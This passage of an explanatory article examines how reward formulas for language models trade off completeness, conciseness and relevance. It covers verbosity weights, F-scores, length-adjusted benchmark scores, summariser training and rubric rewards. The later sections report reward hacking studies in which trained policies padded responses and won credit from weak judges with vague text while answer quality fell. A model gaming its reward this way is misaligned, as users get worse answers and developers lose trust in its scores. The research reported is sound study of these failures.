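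The standard can also favour answers that many readers would find too long. When Wu and colleagues asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St Louis, ChatGPT's one-sentence answer was that they moved there in 1995 and kept the St Louis name until 2015. The answer from Wu and colleagues' own policy covered what the Rams are, their founding in Cleveland and their move to Los Angeles, and mentioned St Louis only in the fourth sentence. Wu and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as mostly concise and factual but lacking the background needed to clarify ambiguous questions. The first three sentences of background seem to add little for a reader asking this question, though the criticism may hold for others.

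### Verbosity as one attribute among several

Wang and colleagues argue that their HelpSteer2 reward models are less likely to rate a response highly just because it is long, since the models predict verbosity as a separate attribute. The developer must then decide how much weight to give the verbosity score, and Wang's team used different weights for different purposes.

| Attribute | Ranking benchmark responses, 340B model | Ranking benchmark responses, 70B model | Training policies with the 70B model |
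|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |

Verbosity counted against a response on the RewardBench benchmark but had no weight in the reward used to train policies. Irrelevance could still lower that reward through correctness, and repetition could lower it through coherence. Responses still didn't get longer, averaging 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning and 1,497 after it, although training lasted only 64 steps.

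Leaving verbosity out of training was probably sensible. A negative weight would penalise rich detail as well as rambling, since both raise the verbosity score. At a weight of −0.40, one extra point of verbosity lowers the reward as much as losing half a point of correctness, whether or not the reader needed the detail.

With a fixed weight, less verbosity also always raises the reward or always lowers it. Requesting a specific level of verbosity, as Wang and colleagues did with the original HelpSteer data, avoids this. For HelpSteer2 they requested 2 out of 4, which gave better responses than the maximum they had requested earlier.

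### Relevance rewards in later work

Later studies used larger policies than T5-large and different measures of relevance. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built rewards from simple measurements instead of human judgments. They multiplied a response's length by the share of its three-word sequences that weren't repeats and by its similarity to the question. For closed questions, which have a definite answer, another version replaced length and similarity to the question with similarity to a reference answer. They trained a Llama-2-7B policy with each reward and used GPT-4 to judge which sentences in the responses were relevant.

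| Reward | Average tokens | Relevant sentences | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 126 | 85.9% | 15.9% |
| Length | 351 | 76.5% | 16.9% |
| Length and non-repetition | 285 | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| Length, non-repetition and relevance | 305 | 84.8% | 23.2% |
| Separate reward for closed questions | 243 | 85.1% | 23.4% |

As in the T5 experiment, the relevance reward limited the damage from the other rewards but didn't raise relevance above its starting level. The relevance reward also wasn't enough on its own. When Kim and Seo rewarded only similarity to the question, the policy didn't improve as measured by a stronger reward model.

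The separate reward for closed questions mattered more on another dataset, where a policy trained with the same reward for every question scored 22.6 on a set of standard language tasks, down from 34.9 before training. With the separate reward, the score stayed at 34.9. A closed question, such as how many films are in a series, has one right answer, so a reward for length only encourages the policy to add unnecessary text.

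*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines accuracy, detail and relevance in one reward. If a response makes T factual claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference model's, otherwise 0].

The judge's term is based on relevance and general quality. It is the only one of the three terms that can discourage a supported but irrelevant claim, because adding such a claim raises the other two. For example, if the exact answer about gases contains three supported claims, adding the remark about gravity raises the accuracy term from 3/4 to 4/5.

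The relevance term therefore needs enough weight to affect the result. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the relevance term. Scores on long answers differed by less than two points, perhaps because the term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. With the full reward, the share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a broader set of prompts. These gains were about a tenth of the published ones, and the answers became less detailed. The test used less training than the original, so it doesn't rule out the method.

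### When weights fail to set priorities

The T5 experiment suggests that a developer can adjust the balance between relevance and completeness by changing one weight. But training may favor whichever reward is easiest to increase. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the whole response, including reasoning, within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points on a set of competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the limit.

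With Liu and colleagues' training method, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of overlong outputs from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. A similar rule for chat could withhold the brevity reward from responses that omit something the reader needs, but the grader would have to be able to detect such omissions.

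Adding the rewards before scaling them can also hide how much better one response is than another. Suppose a group has two responses, one that earns neither of two rewards and one that earns both. GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so the better response gets the same advantage as if it had earned only one reward. Liu and colleagues scale each reward separately before adding them, so earning both rewards gives twice the advantage of earning one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem, in which rewards with a larger numerical range dominate the scaling.

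The same conflict arises in summaries. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries and treated the shorter summary in each pair as the more concise one. People preferred the longer summary in 60 per cent of pairs. Training on a weighted sum of the two goals generally improved results on the goal with more weight and worsened them on the other. The paper's method adjusts each training step to reduce such conflicts, and it improved results on both goals for two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the models favoured the better summary in existing pairs, not the quality of new summaries.

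Another option is to multiply scores instead of adding them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so a policy can't easily make up for a bad score with a good one. The harmonic mean has a similar effect. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, after adjusting each score relative to the lowest in its group. On news summaries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.943 across the four criteria when trained on the product and 0.922 when trained on the sum. The same automatic tool supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so people reading the summaries might not notice the difference.

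Training on those four criteria alone could make the summaries drastically shorter. The team therefore added a reward for compressing the source about as much as human summaries do, which penalises summaries that are too short as well as too long.

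## Combining completeness and conciseness in one score

A developer who wants to rank summaries, or train a model on their scores, usually needs a single number for each summary. In the example with ten key facts, whether summary A or B ranks higher depends on how we combine completeness and conciseness. A covers nine facts, but six of its fifteen sentences support none of them. B covers six facts in five sentences and includes nothing else.

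| | Completeness | Conciseness | Average | Harmonic mean | F-score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Summary B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

B has the higher average and the higher harmonic mean, but A has a much higher F-score.

### What an average lets through

R stands for completeness and P for conciseness, after recall and precision. In their average, (P + R)/2, a point of either counts the same, however high or low the scores are, so an excellent score can make up for a terrible one. If a model copies out the whole source, and one sentence in ten supports a key fact, completeness is 1.00, conciseness is 0.10 and the average is 0.55, which is higher than the average for a real summary that scores 0.50 on both.

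The harmonic mean reverses that order:

harmonic mean = 2PR / (P + R).

With the harmonic mean, the copied source now scores 0.18, while the real summary still scores 0.50. The larger of two positive scores is less than their sum, so their harmonic mean is less than twice the smaller score. If conciseness is 0.10, the combined score stays below 0.20 even when completeness is perfect. When the two scores are close, the harmonic mean is almost the same as the average, so the choice between them matters mainly for summaries that score much higher on one criterion than the other.

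For a set of summaries, the order of the calculation matters too. Suppose a model writes one summary that scores 1.00 for completeness and 0.20 for conciseness, and another that scores 0.20 and 1.00. The model averages 0.60 on each measure, so the harmonic mean of those averages is also 0.60. But each summary has a harmonic mean of only 0.33. Calculating the harmonic mean for each summary before averaging prevents a rambling summary and a sparse one from offsetting each other's low scores.

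### What β assumes about the reader

The harmonic mean gives completeness and conciseness equal weight. A weighted version is

F = 1 / ( a/P + (1 − a)/R ),

where a is the weight of conciseness. Few readers could say what value of a suits them. In *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on search systems, van Rijsbergen linked the weight to a more practical question: at what ratio between the two scores would the user give up a little of one for an equal amount of the other? Let β be that ratio of completeness to conciseness.

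A small rise in P raises F at the rate F² × a/P², and a small rise in R raises it at the rate F² × (1 − a)/R². An equal exchange leaves F unchanged when the two rates match, which happens when

(R/P)² = (1 − a)/a.

Replacing R/P with β gives a = 1/(1 + β²). Putting that into the first formula gives the F-score:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary harmonic mean. When β is 0, the score counts only conciseness, and as β grows without limit, the score approaches completeness alone. The course slides *Lecture 9 Information Retrieval* describe a β of 2 as a common choice.

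With β = 2, when the two scores are equal, one point of completeness raises the combined score as much as β², or four, points of conciseness. This is a stronger preference than "completeness matters twice as much", which is how people often read it. A point of either score has the same effect only when completeness is twice as high as conciseness, for example 0.80 and 0.40. This weighting might suit a paralegal who must not miss anything, but not someone glancing at a phone.

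A high β also reduces the penalty for padding. With β = 2, a summary that contains every key fact but is four fifths padding scores 0.56, while a summary with 0.50 for both completeness and conciseness scores 0.50.

We can calculate the β at which the ranking changes instead of choosing β in advance. A and B have equal F-scores when β² = 1.2, or β is about 1.1. A wins above that value and B wins below it, so a reader who cares only slightly more about completeness than conciseness should prefer A. Other comparisons are less sensitive to β. On the average scores in Zhou and colleagues' conversation benchmark, GPT-5 has a higher F-score than GLM-4.6-Thinking, the most concise model, unless β is below 0.44. Publishing these break-even points would let readers apply their own preferences.

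### Reporting a curve, or setting a word limit

A grader can also report both scores and show which pairs are the best available. One summary beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Neither A nor B beats the other, but A without its six unneeded sentences would score 0.90 and 1.00 and beat both the original A and B, whichever measure the reader values more. The pairs that no other pair beats form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the reader's preference matters only for choosing among them.

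A trade-off curve between completeness and conciseness is meaningful only if the summaries on it are alternatives for the same document. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, calculated a frontier from 13,348 document–summary pairs and found that each extra point of completeness came with a loss of about 1.8 points of conciseness. But their frontier mixes summaries of different documents, some of which are easier to summarise than others. It also leaves out summaries with perfect scores on both measures, any one of which would beat every other point on the curve.

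Liu and colleagues also report that when they keep only summaries with at least one score above a threshold, the correlation between the two scores falls from −0.04 at a threshold of 0.5 to −0.85 at 0.9. The filter itself could cause much of that fall. If two unrelated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same filter would produce a rank correlation of about −0.33 at 0.5 and −0.67 at 0.9. Completeness and conciseness do compete, but probably less strongly than the reported correlations suggest.

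A simpler method is to set a word limit and score only completeness. If every summary must fit within 100 words, an unneeded sentence takes the place of a needed one, so the completeness score alone discourages padding. Suppose every sentence in A and B is 20 words long and each useful sentence in A states one fact. With a 100-word limit, only five of A's sentences fit, so A scores at most 0.50 and B scores 0.60. With a 300-word limit, A scores 0.90 and B still scores 0.60.

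The limit therefore serves the same purpose as β but is easier to explain to a writer. It works best when space is actually limited, as on a phone screen or in a one-page briefing. Once all the key facts fit, a completeness score doesn't penalize padding in the remaining space.

### Adjusting a score for length

A third option is to grade the content first and then adjust the score for length. OpenAI does this on HealthBench, its benchmark of responses about health, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. Graders check responses to both against rubrics, and a longer response has more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the rule, which amounts to

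adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000) / 500.

Here L is the length of the response in characters, and scores run from 0 to 100. The penalty k is 2.99 points on the main version of HealthBench, 1.47 on Professional, 3.92 on Hard, and 0.20 on Consensus. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and a shorter one gains points.

On HealthBench, the rule matters most for the model with the longest responses. The Instant figures in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

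| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score, but after the adjustment it ranks last of the five models in the first group. Its responses are about 2,000 characters longer than those of GPT-5.1 Instant and score 13.4 points higher before the adjustment, but only 1.3 points higher after it.

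OpenAI estimated the length penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores changed with length. The penalty therefore reflects how much extra text typically raises the grader's score, not the burden of reading it for a patient or doctor. Another 500 characters on HealthBench improve the adjusted score only if they raise the raw score by more than 2.99 points. Like the length-controlled win rate, the penalty doesn't account for whether those characters contain a necessary warning or a recap.

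Varying the verbosity of the same models is better than comparing long-winded models with brief ones, because those models may differ in other ways. But the straight-line adjustment gives odd results for very short responses. An empty response that earned no rubric points would score 15.7 on HealthBench Hard under this rule, compared with 20.2 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

Other evaluators have adopted the rule. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares 22 recent models on medical tasks, adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length but not the pass rates for individual kinds of rubric criteria. The two measures can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 84.2 per cent of the criteria for complete information, weighted by importance, while GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9 per cent but had the higher adjusted score in 9 of 14 medical categories. Length may be part of the reason, but GPT-6 Astra also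 did better on other kinds of criteria, including communication and information gathering.

### Training a summariser on a fixed combination

A model trained on a combined score learns that score's assumptions. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeedSum, a dataset built to find out which kinds of feedback produce better summaries. The feedback comes from language models because detailed human annotation is expensive. Annotating the 2,025 summaries in UniSumEval for three qualities cost more than $30,000.

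The team took 14,000 texts, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings, and had 13 models summarise them. After removing failures, they had about 125,000 summaries with feedback. They then compared four kinds of feedback:

- a single overall rating from 1 to 5 by a small model, Llama 3 8B
- a single overall rating by a larger model, Llama 3 70B
- separate ratings from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, also by the larger model
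- separate percentages for the same three qualities, which the larger model calculated by checking sentences and key facts as in FineSurE

For the last two kinds, the overall score was the average of the three scores. A summary that scored high (at least 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent) could be paired as the preferred summary with a clearly lower-scoring one as the rejected summary. The team used 92,000 pairs of each kind to train Llama 3 8B by direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The table shows the automatic scores of the trained models' summaries, in per cent.

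| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| One rating, small model | 83.6 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| One rating, large model | 87.8 | 59.5 | 51.4 |
| Three ratings, large model | 88.9 | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Three percentages, large model | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

A larger grader helped, but splitting one rating into three made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from checking individual sentences and key facts. Song and colleagues think this is because the coarse ratings mainly separated newer language models from older summarisers. With three ratings, the older systems supplied 81 per cent of the rejected summaries and 5 per cent of the preferred ones. With percentages based on the sentence and key-fact checks, they supplied 31 per cent of the rejected summaries and 19 per cent of the preferred ones. More pairs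 therefore compared two summaries by modern models, which differed less obviously and gave the trained model more to learn.

The automatic test used the same scoring method as the best feedback, which could have favored the model trained on that feedback. But human annotators, who matched facts and sentences in a smaller sample, also gave this model the highest scores on all three measures. It beat Llama 3 70B without this training, which is nearly ten times as large. The team released the model as SummLlama3-8B.

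Human evaluation gave much higher conciseness scores than automatic evaluation, with 78.4 per cent against 45.0 for the untrained model. The two tests used different lists of key facts, which may account for much of the difference. Any formula that combines completeness and conciseness scores also depends on which list is used.

Song and colleagues then trained models on pairs chosen for just one quality. The last column of the table is the plain average of the other three.

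| Quality used to choose pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 63.2 |
| Faithfulness | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| Completeness | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 | 64.1 |
| Conciseness | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 | 75.4 |
| Average of all three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 |

Training for conciseness doubled the conciseness score but lowered completeness by nine points. Training for completeness made the summaries slightly less faithful and less concise. Faithfulness and conciseness were easier to combine, since training for faithfulness also raised conciseness by almost 24 points.

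The model trained only for conciseness has the highest average, even higher than the model trained on that average. It covers fewer than half of the key facts, but its gain in conciseness more than makes up for the loss. If we combine only completeness and conciseness, the ranking of this model and SummLlama depends on the formula: the conciseness model leads on the average (0.69 to 0.64), the two tie on the harmonic mean (0.64 each), and SummLlama leads with β = 2 (0.62 to 0.54).

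A similar problem appeared when the team tried another training method, KTO, which learns from summaries marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. The average score was 73.0 per cent, almost the same as SummLlama's, but training had lowered faithfulness to 80.9 per cent and raised conciseness to 78.8 per cent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may not be the best choice for training on several qualities.

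### Letting the user choose the balance

A model trained on one fixed combination carries the same preference into every summary, even when a user asks for something else. Liu and colleagues tried to make the balance adjustable. Their prompts ask the model to put completeness first, to put conciseness first or to balance the two, and training uses the ratio

completeness / conciseness

to check whether the summary fits the request. Summary A has a ratio of 1.5 and summary B has a ratio of 0.6.

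For each document, the model writes a summary, and the training program compares its ratio of completeness to conciseness with the ratios of 14 existing summaries from FeedSum. Training makes the new summary less likely if another summary fits the prompt better. A better fit means a higher ratio if the prompt asks for completeness, a lower ratio if it asks for conciseness, and a ratio whose logarithm is closer to zero if it asks for balance. The logarithm is zero when the two scores are equal.

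The ratio does not measure quality. Scores of 0.90 and 0.90 have the same ratio as 0.10 and 0.10, and a very poor summary with scores of 0.30 and 0.10 has a higher ratio than summary A. Liu and colleagues therefore add two terms based on the sum of the scores. One makes the model assign higher probabilities to better summaries, and the other discourages new summaries that score below the best existing one.

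The plain sum has the same weakness as the average, so the team adjusts it to suit the prompt when ranking the summaries. In the balanced setting, the adjusted score is

S = R + P − δ × |R − P|.

If δ is 0.1, a summary with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.92, while one with 0.5 on both gets 1.00. The harmonic mean penalizes the imbalance much more, giving 0.18 and 0.50. In the other two settings, the adjusted score is a weighted sum. When the prompt asks for completeness, for example, the score is (1 + δ)R + (1 − δ)P.

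The team trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it on 600 documents, with GPT-4o scoring the summaries.

| Prompt asks for | Completeness before training | Conciseness before training | Completeness after training | Conciseness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Balance | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conciseness | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

After training, the balanced summaries appear more complete than those meant to be complete. This is because the rows cover different summaries. Liu and colleagues excluded summaries with perfect scores on both measures from the completeness and conciseness rows, reasoning that there was nothing left to trade off, but kept them in the balanced row. They published the share of perfect summaries, so the next table adds them back for the same model and for SummLlama. Each cell gives completeness first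 and conciseness second.

| Prompt asks for | Before training | SummLlama | Trained with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.78, 0.72 |
| Balance | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.68, 0.97 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Conciseness | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.62, 0.99 | 0.68, 0.95 |

The three settings now fall in the expected order. At every setting, training with the ratio either raised both scores above the original model's or raised one and matched the other. The main advantage over SummLlama is that users have more choice. SummLlama's balanced summaries score about the same as the new model's concise ones, so they lean towards brevity even when the prompt asks for balance. The new model gives up some conciseness to include more key facts when the user wants them.

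People could also tell which summaries were more complete. Five annotators compared pairs with the same number of sentences, written under different settings, and their choices matched the settings 85 per cent of the time on average. The test didn't cover conciseness, for which the evidence is weaker. When a different automatic grader rated the summaries from 1 to 5, those written for conciseness instead of completeness scored lower on completeness (2.86 against 3.54) but only slightly higher on conciseness (3.90 against 3.87). That grader's conciseness ratings hardly varied for any model, so it may be bad at detecting differences in conciseness.

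The researchers in both studies chose the weights without asking readers how much detail they wanted. The annotators only matched facts to sentences or picked the more complete summary. If readers compared summaries such as A and B, their choices would be evidence about the right weight. Someone who prefers A has a β above 1.1, provided that the F-score describes their taste, and further choices could narrow the range. A formula can't determine that preference, but it can apply it to thousands of summaries once it is known.

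## Rubric rewards that count what is included, and how to count what is not needed

A combined score needs to measure both conciseness and completeness, but the rubrics that developers use to train chat models mostly measure completeness. Gunjal and colleagues' reward, for example, subtracts nothing for text that meets no criterion. The padded answer about atmospheric gases scored below the maximum of 1 only because one of the four criteria required brevity.

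### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

A rubric writer can list what a good answer about the three most common gases in the atmosphere should contain, but can't list everything it should leave out, because a response could stray into any number of irrelevant topics, such as gravity, the Moon or the history of chemistry.

Rubric writers also have a reason to avoid prohibitions. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, includes a prompt that flags criteria about what a response should not do, because a response that says nothing would pass them. The prompt makes exceptions for necessary safety criteria and a few others. An empty response shouldn't earn points, but a rubric without prohibitions has few ways to penalize a response for including unnecessary material.

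Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics in RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics written by language models. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which are about avoiding something such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest was unclassified. In OpenAI's HealthBench, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent.

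Longer responses tend to score higher on rubrics like these. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. The prompts changed the content as well as the length, so some of the extra points were probably deserved. But adjusting for length moved Kimi-K3 from fourth to second among ten models on the standardised scenarios.

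### What a policy learns from a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric reward by getting the judge to credit criteria its responses don't meet, or by meeting the criteria while its responses get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

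The weak judge often gave the policy undeserved credit. Late in training, the panel unanimously rejected 65 per cent of the criteria it had newly credited, up from 39 per cent near the start. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion asked for, leaving only general statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. A policy trained with such a judge can earn points with vague text that doesn't help the reader.

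A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. When the panel of three models graded with the rubrics, it preferred the responses of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of the medical prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent. The panel's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the trained model got worse.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
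|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and relevance by about 1.1. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met 42.5 per cent of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6 per cent, but slightly fewer of the absence-based ones. Safety disclaimers increased most. Before training, the policy met 25.6 per cent of the criteria that required one. After training, it met 60.4 per cent, but the panel's safety ratings didn't improve.

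The instructions for grading without a rubric may have lowered the ratings of the trained model's long responses. Under these instructions, the judge rates conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and should score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. But the model's lower ratings for factual correctness are hard to explain as a matter of taste.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the structure of the rubrics caused the padding, but they describe their evidence as correlational. During training, responses to a given prompt tended to get longer as they met more presence-based criteria (correlation 0.53), while absence-based criteria showed no such link. The damage was also smaller on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry more weight. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of rubrics differ in other ways, including who wrote them.

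### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to rewards that add up points, because a response can miss the one piece of advice that matters and make up the points with several things the user didn't ask for. The paper tests this by training a four-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and changing one thing at a time.

In the table, appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used to train the policy. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's full rubrics.

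| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria rewritten as a few broad requirements | 36.8 | 35.0 |

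Halving the length limit made responses 42 per cent shorter but hardly less inappropriate, so length wasn't the main problem, and a length penalty might have done little good. Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only when a response met every item in it recovered about a third of the loss, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

None of these rewards returned appropriateness to its starting level. Under the best of them, which the paper calls ProRubric, responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The paper attributes this to adding the groups' scores together, which means extra material can still raise the total.

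The damage from rubric training varies by task. On writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 292 of 300 comparisons made without a rubric. On science questions, the result depended on the judge: DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model 262 times and the original 3 times, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original 151 times and the trained model 15 times. Because judges can disagree this much, a single judge's win rate is weak evidence that a rubric reward has helped or harmed.

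A rubric reward can also subtract points for faults. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses physicians' rubrics for health data tasks into 29 general criteria. Its reward adds a point for each positive criterion a response meets and subtracts one for each undesirable behaviour it shows. A judge selects the criteria that suit each prompt, so developers can write a prohibition once and reuse it. Policies trained this way scored about as well on physicians' own rubrics as those trained on criteria written for each prompt, but we can't tell from those scores alone whether the responses were padded.

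### Giving each sentence credit

A more direct remedy is to measure how much of a response is needed to satisfy the rubric. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward called FORK, which combines rubric coverage, as recall, with a measure of precision that a judge calculates in several steps.

First, a language model splits the response into units of about one sentence. It discards greetings, headings and transitions, so the policy is not penalized for them. A judge then decides which criteria the response meets and lists every unit that helps meet each one.

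Each criterion then has one point of credit to share equally among its units. If K(j) units help to meet criterion j, and m(j, i) is 1 when unit i is among them and 0 otherwise, the unit's total credit is

credit(i) = sum over criteria j of m(j, i) / K(j).

Criteria that no unit meets give no credit. The weights in the rubric don't matter at this stage, so a sentence that meets an optional criterion can get as much credit as one that meets an essential criterion.

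Suppose a rubric for the padded answer about atmospheric gases has one criterion for each gas. Two units name each gas, so each unit gets half a point for that gas.

| Unit | Nitrogen | Oxygen | Argon | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere is a layer of gases that gravity holds around the Earth. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of it is nitrogen. | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Next comes oxygen. | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
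| Argon is third. | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| In short, the top three are nitrogen, oxygen and argon. | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |

The remark about gravity gets no credit, as it should. Without the recap, the three sentences that name gases would get a full point each, so repetition does dilute credit. But the recap gets three times as much credit as any sentence it repeats, because it receives a share from all three criteria.

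Next, the judge chooses a threshold for this response using the question, the units and their credits, but not the rubric. A question that calls for a long list may justify a low threshold, since many units can share one criterion. Units with credit at or above the threshold count as necessary, but units with no credit never do.

No threshold alone gives the right result for the padded answer. At ½, the recap and the three sentences it repeats all count as necessary, while at 1, only the recap does. The published prompt deals with this by also telling the judge to remove any necessary unit that duplicates an earlier one, a step missing from the paper's formulas. With that step and a threshold of ½, the judge keeps the three original sentences and removes the recap.

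The judge also checks the facts in each unit. With N = 1 for a necessary unit, C = 1 for a factually correct one, and 0 otherwise,

precision = (sum of N × C over all units) / (number of units).

A sentence therefore lowers precision if it is either unnecessary or false. This avoids the problem with Wu and colleagues' sum, where the remark about gravity gained more for being true than it lost for being irrelevant.

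Finally, the reward is the F-score of precision and recall. The padded answer has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.75 when β is 1. The incomplete answer, "Nitrogen and oxygen", has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives 0.80. Raising β to 1.25, the other value that Ryu and colleagues mainly used, puts the padded answer ahead, 0.79 to 0.77. "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon" scores 1 at both values of β.

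### What precision changed

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues, on the same number of RubricHub medical prompts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplied the rewards and GPT-5.4 graded the results. For the win rate in the table, GPT-5.4 compared the trained model's responses with the original model's, without using a rubric. Recall, precision and win rate are percentages.

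| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with more weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Coverage, with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
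| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

Compared with the coverage reward, FORK lowered recall by 3.2 points, cut the average length by more than 60 per cent and raised the win rate from 3.1 to 68.0 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 10.6 per cent instead of 3.1, but that figure is for the version that adds criteria during training.) Rewarding the judge's overall preference produced almost as high a win rate as FORK, but its recall was 5 points lower.

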